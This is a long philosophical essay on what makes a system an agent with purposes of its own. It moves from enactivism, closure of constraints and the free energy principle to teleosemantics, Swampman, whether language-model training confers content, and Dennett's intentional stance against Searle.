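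Individuality requires the system itself, not an observer, to separate what belongs to it from what doesn't. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them, and a gas in a container has no limits except the container's. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on endlessly. But this regress stops if only *some* agents mark themselves off, so the argument doesn't show that all agents must. An engineer could accept it and still call a robot an agent, with limits that people have drawn for it.

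Normativity requires that the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's own body, but it can't succeed or fail by any standard, so it isn't an action. Barandiaran and colleagues draw on Jonas to explain where a standard could come from without a designer. Jonas wrote of metabolism in 1968 that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". An organism ought to do certain things in the sense that it will cease to exist if it doesn't.

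Interactional asymmetry requires that the system, more than its surroundings, controls how the two interact. The obvious test would be to ask which side supplies the energy. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used that test, and it led them to class a soaring bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the bird steers with slight movements of its wings even though the wind does most of the work. Measuring which side has more influence over the course of events doesn't help either. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move almost identically for most of the way down. The difference lies in how the fall began, which they express like this:

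dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The agent and the environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the last equation, the agent changes a few of those conditions, p, during some period T. For example, the diver uses her muscles to leave the ledge, and after that gravity can produce nearly all of her motion.

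According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane and the molecules inside, so it is an individual. It controls its encounter with the sugar by changing how often its flagella, the whip-like threads that drive it, reverse their rotation, so the interaction is asymmetrical. The sugar keeps its metabolism going, so its swimming can go well or badly by a standard that comes from its own existence. A cell that swells because water seeps in through its membrane is also an individual, but it isn't doing anything. A kitten isn't doing anything when its mother warms it either, even though it needs the warmth.

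The bacterium in *Defining Agency* steers according to its metabolism, but much of the steering of *Escherichia coli* does not depend on metabolism. In the 1960s the American biochemist Julius Adler found that these bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use, and that some mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim towards it. They are responding to signals from receptors on their surface, regardless of their energy supply. Barandiaran and colleagues remark in a footnote that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state, is really an outside constraint on the agent. Applied strictly, this would count against treating much of *E. coli*'s steering as agency. One could answer that ancestors with these receptors found more food, but then the norm comes from the history of the species as well as from the cell's present organisation.

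In the finished definition, an agent is an autonomous system that regulates its interaction with its environment in ways that help to sustain it. "Autonomous" means that the system is a network in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The definition doesn't mention life, and the processes can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Being alive is therefore enough for agency, at least where survival requires regulating one's surroundings, but it may not be necessary. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) has since applied the same idea to everything from protocells to human beings. He thinks we can't describe human agency without norms, intentions and reasons.

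### A circle of parts

This definition of autonomy is too broad. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain, and returns to the sea through rivers. Each process depends on another and would stop without it, so the water cycle seems to qualify as an autonomous system. It still isn't an agent, because it doesn't regulate anything in order to keep itself going. But the definition was supposed to explain what makes something a self with norms of its own.

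In *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) argues that the enactive definition considers only processes and so misses how an organism's activity and its physical structure depend on each other. Maturana and Varela left this gap on purpose, since they excluded energy from their account of autopoiesis. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, also find the theory of autopoiesis too abstract and say that it neglects thermodynamics and the instability of living systems.

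To fill the gap, Nave turns to closure of constraints, an idea that Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno developed. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being altered by it in the time the process takes. A pipe constrains a flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction. The enzyme can convert hundreds of molecules a second, and each conversion leaves it unchanged. But enzymes break down over hours or days and have to be replaced. One constraint depends on another if the process that repairs or replaces the first needs the second to channel it. A set of constraints has closure when each one depends on another in the set and also helps to maintain one.

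A cell with only three parts would look like this. A transport protein in the membrane lets in the raw materials from which the cell replaces its worn-out enzymes. An enzyme speeds up the reaction that makes fatty molecules for the membrane. The membrane holds the transport protein in place and in its working shape, which such proteins usually lose outside a membrane. If an arrow means "helps to maintain", the diagram is a circle:

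transport protein → enzyme → membrane → transport protein

If any one of them is missing for long enough, the other two disappear as well. Real cells have thousands of parts, including the ribosomes that assemble proteins, in many overlapping circles of dependence. "Closure" means only that the constraints depend on one another in a closed circle. The cell itself still takes in food and expels waste all the time.

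This is a more exact version of Kant's remark about the leaves and trunk of a tree, and spells out the kind of circle that Sachs found in organisms but not in torpedoes. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace eight rival notions of closure and complain that people constantly confuse them with feedback loops and with patterns that last only while energy flows through them. Flames and hurricanes are such patterns, but calling it a confusion to equate them with closure doesn't show what they lack.

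### The thermostat, the flame and the hurricane

The thermostat is the easiest case. Its sensor and switch constrain the flow of heat, but its activity doesn't rebuild either of them. A factory made them, and if somebody turns the thermostat off for a year, it will work as before when turned back on.

A defender of the thermostat might propose one that keeps running only if it succeeds at its task. Nave found something close to this in the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, in a basement near Reading. The centre keeps the voltage steady at 400 kilovolts across about five thousand miles of power lines. If demand rises, it can order a power station in Snowdonia to release water stored near the top of a mountain. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it fails to match supply to demand, it will stop working once its backup generators run out. One professor of civil engineering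 called it "in some respects closer to an organism than a machine".

Nave disagrees, because only the centre's activity depends on its success, whereas an organism's existence depends on its activity. The centre's transistors and copper wires stay intact in a blackout and work again when the power returns. If a cell goes without energy for long enough, its enzymes and membrane fall apart, and supplying sugar afterwards won't restore them.

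This contrast is too sharp. Laboratories keep bacteria in deep freezers for years without any metabolism, and many of them start to grow again after thawing. Copper and silicon also decay eventually. Nave could reply that freezing stops the decay of the parts as well as their repair, and that a bacterium at a temperature where it can live has no such protection. This seems right, but it suggests that the important difference is repair rather than fragility. A soap bubble is more fragile than a bacterium, but unlike the bacterium it doesn't replace its own decaying parts, and neither does the control centre.

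A flame is harder to exclude because it helps to keep itself going. It doesn't make its wick, and slowly burns it away, but its hot zone and the upward current of gas sustain each other, so they might seem to form a small circle of constraints. Supporters of closure generally answer that the flame produces only one constraint, its overall pattern of heat and flow, whereas an organism has many constraints with different roles.

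The hurricane is a harder case for this answer, because its warm core and the ring of storms around its eye could count as two constraints. The warm core lowers the pressure at the surface, which draws in moist air from over the sea. The air rises in the ring and releases heat, which keeps the core warm. The core and the ring thus help to maintain each other. They also behave like constraints, since they can last for days, while any given parcel of air passes through much sooner.

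One way to tell whether two parts are distinct is to try separating them. An enzyme extracted from a cell will still speed up its reaction in a test tube, at least for a while, so it is distinct from the membrane it helps to maintain. A hurricane's warm core couldn't be removed and made to draw in air somewhere else, so the core and the ring are better understood as two aspects of one flow. Ruling out the hurricane is therefore reasonable, but the decision depends on how we count constraints and is less secure than ruling out the thermostat.

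Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity gives a second reason to exclude hurricanes and flames, one that doesn't depend on counting. A hurricane stirs up colder water from below, which cools the sea that feeds it, so it tends to weaken if it stays in one place. It has no mechanism for detecting the weakening and steering to warmer water, and it moves with the surrounding winds. A flame doesn't move to a new candle either. Closure excludes the grid's control centre, although the centre regulates very well, and adaptivity excludes the hurricane even if we grant that it has closure.

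### The free energy principle

A rival theory, the British neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, tries to derive self-maintenance, and much else, from a single mathematical idea. Its practical implication for organisms is "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

The argument begins from the observation that anything that lasts spends most of its time in a small part of the range of its possible states. A living person's temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37 °C. The *surprisal* of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, and does not refer to a feeling of surprise. A state with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a surprisal of about 9.2. For a person, a temperature of 30 °C has a high surprisal, and someone who avoids such states stays alive.

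An organism can't calculate the surprisal of its sensory input directly, because that would mean considering everything that might have caused the input. It can work with a different quantity, the free energy F:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here o is the sensory input and D measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of that input is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal, and keeping F low keeps the surprisal low. A shivering walker can lower F either by improving her guess about why she is cold or by putting on a coat to change her sensations. Friston's principle would therefore connect staying alive with perceiving and acting, which made it look like an ideal complement to the enactive approach.

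Nave thinks the partnership is a mistake. A pendulum with friction spends nearly all its time hanging straight down, and returns there if pushed. In terms of probabilities, it too avoids surprising states. The cybernetician William Ross Ashby had already accepted this kind of conclusion in 1962, when he claimed that every machine "selects" as it goes to equilibrium and that the interesting cases differ only in scale. According to Nave, anyone who describes organisms this way must accept either that goals are just a convenient way of talking, and organisms don't really have them, or that pendulums have goals too. She calls the second option "mathematically-motivated animism".

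Supporters of the principle have tried to draw the line within it. Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues, in *The Markov Blankets of Life* (2018), separate systems such as pendulums, which respond only to what is happening now, from systems that model the future results of their own actions. This distinguishes a person from a pendulum, but a test based on foresight also ranks the grid's control centre above a bacterium, because the control centre forecasts the weather and electricity demand and looks much further ahead.

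Another possible defence is that the principle was never meant to separate life from everything else. Conservation of energy applies to pendulums as well as people, and physicists don't reject it for that reason. This is a fair reply, and Nave's argument doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer use the principle as enactivists wanted to, to explain why organisms have purposes and machines don't.

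Nave's deeper objection is that organisms have no fixed list of variables and no fixed rules for how those variables change. Without both, we can't say which states are surprising for an organism. Organisms replace their parts, she argues, and what they can do changes in ways nobody could have listed beforehand. A caterpillar that kept to the states typical of caterpillars would never become a moth. We could choose probabilities that cover the caterpillar's whole life cycle, since we already know how it goes, but it is harder to see how to do the same for an animal doing something new.

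Nave does not count this as a victory for enactivism, because showing that organisms differ from machines does not show that the difference gives them purposes. She claims that only a system with closure of constraints can have its own existence as the goal of its activity.

### Ends beyond survival

A cell's continued existence is an effect of what the cell does, but it also helps explain why the cell's parts are there. This is the best reason closure provides for calling it the cell's *goal* and not simply an effect. A heart's pumping supplies the heart itself with blood, whereas its beating sound does nothing for its upkeep, so closure can identify pumping as the heart's function without mentioning a designer or an observer's interests.

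This also partly answers a worry many biologists have. According to a discussion of agency in Quanta Magazine (2026), living things are goal-directed, but talk of agency could distract from the study of how life works. An explanation in terms of closure avoids this problem because it is a claim about how a cell works, and a biochemist can check which molecules depend on which. The argument supports purposes only in a modest sense, and doesn't establish that a cell has a belief about sugar or minds dying.

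But organisms also do things that don't keep them alive. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water. They swim upstream, sometimes for hundreds of miles, living on their own fat and muscle, and most die soon after they spawn. If a salmon's only standard is its own survival, this behaviour is a failure, yet it looks highly purposive. Mossio and Moreno, with Cristian Saborido, have proposed that parents and offspring belong to a single organisation which extends through time, since each generation builds the parts of the next. On this proposal, spawning maintains that organisation rather than the individual salmon. A more direct explanation is that salmon which used themselves up in this way left more descendants than salmon which held back.

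## Purpose as the product of natural selection or training

If Pacific salmon swim to their deaths because salmon that did so left more descendants, the behavior is explained by what earlier salmon did, not by anything the living fish needs. Many philosophers base a general theory of function on such explanations. On this etiological theory (from the Greek for "cause"), a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that explains why organisms still have it. For example, hearts are for pumping because pumping helped ancestral animals leave descendants with similar hearts, while the thumping made no difference.

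The etiological theory gives a new answer to James's question of how an end that does not yet exist can affect what happens now. James thought that the idea of the end had this effect. The etiological theory requires no such idea, because the same end was reached many times in the past and those successes explain why the mechanism exists today.

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two difficulties. A stopped heart does not result in pumping, so it is unclear how pumping could still be its function. The the second difficulty involves a man who grips a live electric pole and cannot let go because of the current. The current flows through him because he grips the pole, and he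 keeps gripping it because the current flows, but conducting electricity is not the function of his grip. Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids both difficulties by specifying natural selection. She defines a part's function as what parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors to spread their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part.

A stopped heart therefore still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. The same reasoning applies to reproductive organs. Testes don't keep a male alive, but he has them because his forefathers' testes made sperm. A trait can also have a function it usually fails to perform. Sperm are for fertilizing eggs, but most never reach one. Traits can lose their functions too. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that were for flying, so some theorists count only recent selection.

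### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantics extends this theory from organs to intentionality. It holds that what an internal state is about depends on the function of the mechanism that makes or uses it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a version in 1984, and Neander later developed a third.

They wanted above all to explain error. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often insects. It also snaps at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. Suppose that a state in the frog's brain represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the state, so it must mean "fly or pellet", and the frog was right about the pellet. Anything else that fooled the frog would be added to the meaning in the same way, so a theory based only on present causes would count every mistake as correct.

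Millikan begins with the mechanism that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the machinery that shoots out the tongue consumes it. That machinery exists because it fed ancestral frogs. It could feed them in the normal way only when the signal coincided with something edible where the tongue landed. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the signal means roughly "frog food there" and is false when a pellet sets it off.

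A signal can have a meaning even if it is usually false. Beavers slap their tails on the water when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. A false alarm wastes a little energy, but missing a predator may be fatal. Even if most splashes were false alarms, a splash could still mean "danger here", because the true alarms explain why beavers respond to splashes at all.

Neander disagrees about the frog. Its visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, and natural selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Selection favoured frogs whose eyes responded to small, dark, moving things, so for Neander the signal means that such a thing is present. The pellet fits this description, so the frog has perceived it correctly. Frogs can still misperceive on her theory, as when some frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, try to catch an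 experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to make Millikan's view look strange. A mutation gives some of the colour-blind kimu a state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and they happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this escape. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. A tortoise, for example, can think of something as food even though nutritiousness is invisible.

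The dispute does less damage to the theory of purpose than to the theory of content. The frog's snap at the pellet fails whether or not the signal from its eye was wrong, because the tongue's function is to catch food and it has caught none. The function of the behaviour is therefore clearer than the meaning of the signal that triggers it. Neander's reading is more useful for explaining how the frog's eye works, and Millikan's for explaining why frogs have such eyes.

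Papineau starts from desires instead. He holds that a desire is for the effect that led natural selection or learning to favour it, and that a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If a woman's desire for food and some belief together send her to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. But people also have desires with no history of success, such as a desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau can answer that the concepts in such a desire got their meaning in simpler thoughts and that people can recombine them, but nobody has yet worked out this answer in full.

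The selection account also gives a function to the steering of the mutant *E. coli* that swim towards a sugar they can't digest, because the same steering led their ancestors to food. A flame has no functions on this account. One candle can light another, but the second flame doesn't inherit the peculiarities of the first, so there are no inherited differences for selection to accumulate.

### Swampman

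In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him forms by accident. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. Nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On the etiological theory, his heart is therefore not for pumping, and on standard versions of teleosemantics, he has no beliefs or desires. Most people find these conclusions hard to accept.

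Millikan accepts it. She had discussed an accidental double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no ideas or intentions, because it would have the wrong history. She replies that she is proposing a theory of what beliefs are, as chemists did for water when they found that it is H2O, and not describing what people have in mind when they talk about beliefs. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, even if people confidently called it that. In a later reply she added that scientific kinds support predictions because there is a reason why their members are alike. Human beings resemble each other because they share ancestors, but Swampman resembles them by coincidence, so we cannot use what we know about human beings to predict anything about him.

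The comparison with water is weaker than it looks. Water's composition explains how it behaves now, including why it boils and what it dissolves. Davidson's evolutionary history explains how he came to have his brain, but when he reaches for a glass, his brain's present state is enough to produce the movement, and Swampman's brain is in the same state. A critic can fairly ask why the hidden nature of a belief should consist in something that makes no difference to what the believer does next. Swampman's deficiency need not last, however, which softens the objection. Many defenders count learning as a form of selection, so on their view he would begin to acquire functions, and states with content, as soon as some of his responses persisted because they had worked.

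Consciousness makes the case harder. Many philosophers think that a person's experiences at a moment depend only on the physical state of his body at that moment. If so, Swampman sees red as soon as Davidson would, and it then seems to him that something is red. This looks like a state that is *about* something. Fred Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on what is inside the body. Neander and Papineau held instead that a being could have experiences without any genuine intentionality.

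### Function without a history

The main rival account would give Swampman's heart a function immediately. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno Bergareche, 2009) defines functions through closure of constraints, so that a part's function is what it contributes to an organisation that in turn maintains the part. A heart's pumping helps explain why the heart still exists, whatever its ancestry. The paper presents this as a way to combine the historical question of why a part exists with the question of what it does now.

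The organisational account also deals well with new traits. If a mutation gives one animal an enzyme that neutralises a poison in its food, it seems natural to say that the enzyme is for neutralising the poison. On the organisational account, the enzyme has that function as soon as it neutralises the poison, but on Neander's definition it has no function in that animal, because selection hasn't yet had a chance to favour it.

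Malfunction is harder for the account to explain. Suppose a patient's heart has failed and a machine is circulating his blood. His body still supplies the heart muscle, but the heart contributes nothing, so on a strict reading of the account it has no function and can't be failing to perform one. Supporters can reply that bodies organised like this one need a heart that pumps. But the patient's body isn't currently organised like that. To say that it ought to be, we have to refer to how it worked last week or to how other human bodies work, and both go beyond its present organisation. Referring to last week concedes much less than referring to a million years of evolution, but it still relies on history.

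The salmon raises a similar problem. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) answers it by letting the self-maintaining organisation extend across generations. Critics reply that the self-maintenance account then becomes the theory it was meant to replace. They argue that a salmon has ovaries because its mother's ovaries produced the egg it came from, which already explains the trait by what earlier instances of it did.

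Some traits destroy their bearer without producing any offspring. When certain viruses infect certain bacteria, the infected cell shuts down or kills itself before the virus can multiply, which protects its neighbours. This response ends the organisation that produced it, but natural selection favoured it because the neighbours are often close relatives with the same genes. A defender of the self-maintenance account could treat the whole colony as the organisation, but would need a reason for doing so other than saving the account.

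Justin Garson has objected that closure of constraints is also too easy to satisfy and lets in simple systems that are not alive, as in the hurricane example. Overall, the historical account does better with the functions biologists study. The new enzyme is a minor problem for it, since biologists can say that the enzyme is useful and wait a few generations before saying what it is for. But the historical account does not explain what is good for the organism itself, which self-maintenance was supposed to do. The salmon's journey and the bacterium's suicide have functions, but it would be strange to say that they are good for the salmon or the bacterium.

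### Training as selection

The etiological theory does not require genes. Its defenders have long allowed that learning can confer functions, and Garson has argued that functions can also arise when some variants last longer than others, even if nothing makes copies of itself. The theory could therefore apply to artificial neural networks, whose internal workings aren't written by hand.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During its first stage of training, the model assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next in a text, and the training program computes an error, or loss, L = −ln p. If p is 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, and if p rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Each weight w then changes a little in whichever direction reduces the loss:

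w → w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The fraction is the slope, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. If the slope is −0.2 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02 and the loss falls by about 0.004. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of words.

Natural selection works on many variants, and the worse ones die, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change a single network. But in both cases a feature is there because of its effects, as Wright's formula requires. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the model produces various answers and training makes the ones that get a high reward more likely.

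Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use this similarity to argue that some states of language models are about the world and not just about words. Such a state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet, because people write about the world they live in and their texts carry information about it. These texts connect a model to the world only indirectly, but most people's connection to quarks is also indirect.

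The second requirement seems harder to meet, because predicting words is a task about words. Their main argument therefore concerns a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers. Suppose these people always prefer the more accurate answer. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia, it might answer "Canberra" or "Sydney", and training raises the probability of "Canberra". Over many such comparisons, training strengthens internal states that track facts, because those states lead to the preferred answers. Such a state has a standard of success that depends on facts about Australia, so it can be wrong, as the frog's signal can.

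Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Other researchers later found patterns in its activity that encoded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they altered such a pattern to encode an opponent's piece as the player's own, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Training had favoured keeping track of the board because this made the next move easier to predict. Ordinary text has no such strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas.

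The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a marginal adjustment at the end of training gave a model intentionality, when the model was already so capable beforehand. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that capability and content are separate, so a simple organism can have states that are about things while a very impressive system might have none. They don't claim that language models understand anything or are conscious, and in a summary written for the final publication in 2026, they suggest that whatever content the models have may not match human concepts.

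The frog problem is harder here because judges reward what they *believe* to be accurate. When the judges are right, a state that tracks the truth and a state that tracks their opinion produce the same answers and earn the same reward, just as flies and small dark moving things coincided for the frog. When the judges are wrong, training favours the state that tracks their opinion. The argument therefore shows that training can give a state some content about the world, since people's opinions are part of the world, but not that the content is about Australia.

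They also accept a machine version of Swampman. They think that if an engineer set a network's weights at random and happened to get exactly those of a trained model, the network's states would have no content. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained model, and no one could tell the two networks apart by examining them.

### Whose target?

Opponents argue that training differs from evolution because people choose what training rewards. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that evolution shaped for feeding and fleeing. He argues that language models have been shaped for linguistic adequacy, and that their selection history is connected to the world only through the human raters.

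Selection by people can't be the whole problem, though. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, and a sheepdog's perception of a straying ewe is about the ewe, whatever the shepherd thinks. Cojocariu could reply that dogs already had dealings with the world before anyone bred them, while a language model had none. This is a better objection, but it depends on a history of feeding and fleeing, and so comes close to saying that only states that once served survival or reproduction can be about anything. Millikan's theory doesn't have this restriction, since it allows functions from learning.

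A different reply does not appeal to training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A part's function is whatever it does to help produce the answers, even if nobody knows about it. The paper compares this to Roman concrete, which resists seawater because its minerals form tiny plates. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but on this view the minerals had the function of forming them.

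This proposal suits engineers, who usually want to know how a model does its present job, not how it came to do it. It also avoids the awkward conclusion about the accidental network, because the network would acquire functions as soon as someone used it. But if a state's content depends on what users intend, its intentionality is derived, like a fuel gauge's. The proposal can therefore explain how a model's states represent things, but it can't support a theory of original intentionality.

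Even if training gives a network content in its own right, the network's purposes could still be extrinsic. Farmers, for example, have bred dairy cows to give far more milk than a calf could drink. On any historical account of function, the large udder has a real function and can malfunction, but the extra milk is for the farmer. The cow's stomach and liver, which natural selection shaped long before there were farmers, serve the cow. A language model has nothing that corresponds to these organs, because training favoured its states only for helping to meet a target that somebody set. Othello-GPT may well have states about the board, but predicting the moves was its trainers' purpose, and nothing in its history gives it another. Dennett would extend the comparison to organisms, since he thinks that they too are survival machines for their genes.

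## Purpose as the interpretation that predicts best

Dennett can treat cows, people and language models alike because his theory depends on how well an observer can predict them, not on their material or origins. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its composition and the laws of nature, as a cook can predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores composition and assumes that the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but this method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe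 given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

The observer starts by assuming that an agent believes the truths that matter to it and that it could have learned from its experience. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation, unlike desires for food, comfort and survival. A chess player who takes this stance towards a computer won't expect it to capture her knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. She may not know which move it will make, but usually only about half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

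Dennett holds that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if this strategy predicts much of its behaviour reliably. On his view, it has desires in the same sense, and there is no deeper sense in which it might lack them. He applied the strategy to clams, and even to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" that the room is warm enough.

Dennett excluded a lectern because interpreting it as an agent doesn't help predict what it will do. Without this restriction, everything would seem to qualify. He admitted that a lectern behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

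Observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett held that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He was responding to the worry that, if usefulness is the test, minds depend on the limitations of the observer. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. Dennett replied that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. Martians who tracked only the particles would not see what these movements have in common.

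The theory also has implications for what a believer's internal states are about. A thermostat's control mechanism would work just as well if connected to a water tank, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. Dennett imagined giving it an eye that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the device would work and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. He thought there was no single point at which real representation begins.

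### Whether the patterns are real

Critics have charged that this makes minds a useful fiction, like the average family with 1.8 children, which is convenient to speak of but which nobody thinks exists. Dennett gave them some grounds. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a view he saw emerging among philosophers: "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, desires".

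Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of black and white dots form five black bars. Random interference then spoils some of the dots. To send the picture to someone dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no signals. A shorter message could describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If interference has changed a fraction q of the dots, an efficient list of exceptions needs about

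900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

With 1 per cent of the dots changed, this is about 73 bits. With 25 per cent changed, it is about 730, which still leaves room for a short description of the bars. With half changed, it is 900, and describing the bars no longer saves anything. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of that description. The bars are therefore still real when 25 per cent of the dots are changed, but not when half are.

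To extend his argument from dots to minds, he used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Anyone can predict the grid's whole future by applying this rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders that run into them. People who know about gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without calculating every cell, though stray debris sometimes makes their predictions wrong.

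Mathematicians have shown how to build a general-purpose computer out of such parts, so the grid could contain a machine that plays chess against itself. Dennett reports an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the display would be about three kilometres across. An observer could work out the machine's next move by tracking trillions of cells through many thousands of ticks, or by asking which move would be best for White. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. It works because the chess game is a real pattern in the changing cells, even though Conway's rule contains nothing about chess.

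The example refutes the charge that the intentional stance only projects patterns onto the world, but it gives no way to choose between rival patterns. Two gamblers betting on the next dot might both get rich, one with a simple rule that often fails and the other with a complicated rule that fails less often. Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about which of them has found *the* pattern, and he thought the same could be true of two interpretations of a person's beliefs. Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain.

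*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and looks for a firmer standard without going as far as Fodor. It asks how hard it is to read a pattern into a physical system faithfully. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the reading. With a chess machine on the grid, a fairly short key could translate streams of gliders into moves. Someone could also "find" a game of chess in the drifting molecules of a cloud, but the key would have to contain the whole game, move by move.

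Even this standard leaves open whether a real pattern in behaviour is a pattern of belief. An electrician advising Dennett on how to protect a water pump from lightning told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking a worse one. His advice was sound and the regularity he described is real, but hardly anyone concludes that lightning wants anything.

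### Searle on attributions that come too cheap

The American philosopher John Searle centred his opposition to Dennett on cases like this. We can say that water *wants* to run downhill and cleverly finds the easiest route, but this is only a manner of speaking, and Searle called it "as-if" intentionality. He argued that if this were enough for a mind, everything would have one, because everything behaves as if it had some purpose. A thirsty man's desire for water, by contrast, is a fact about him, whatever an observer finds useful to say. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality, and it corresponds to what others call original intentionality.

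Dennett's partial answer is that saying water wants to reach the sea adds nothing to saying that gravity pulls it down, except the false suggestion that a stream would climb out of a hollow to get there. The intentional stance is therefore much worse at predicting water than dogs. But Dennett concedes that the stance works a little even for lightning, so for him dogs and lightning differ only in degree. Searle thinks this leaves out the difference that matters.

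According to Searle, the man differs from water in having a brain, or something with the same causal powers as a brain. He regarded intentionality as a biological phenomenon, like digestion or the production of milk. He allowed that people might one day build something that had it, but only by reproducing whatever in the brain causes it, and he denied that running a program could do that.

This claim is about brains, not life in general. On Searle's view, a plant that turns its leaves to the sun only behaves as if it wanted light, and presumably so does a bacterium swimming towards sugar. His view therefore doesn't support those who trace purpose to self-maintenance, even though he agrees with them about thermostats.

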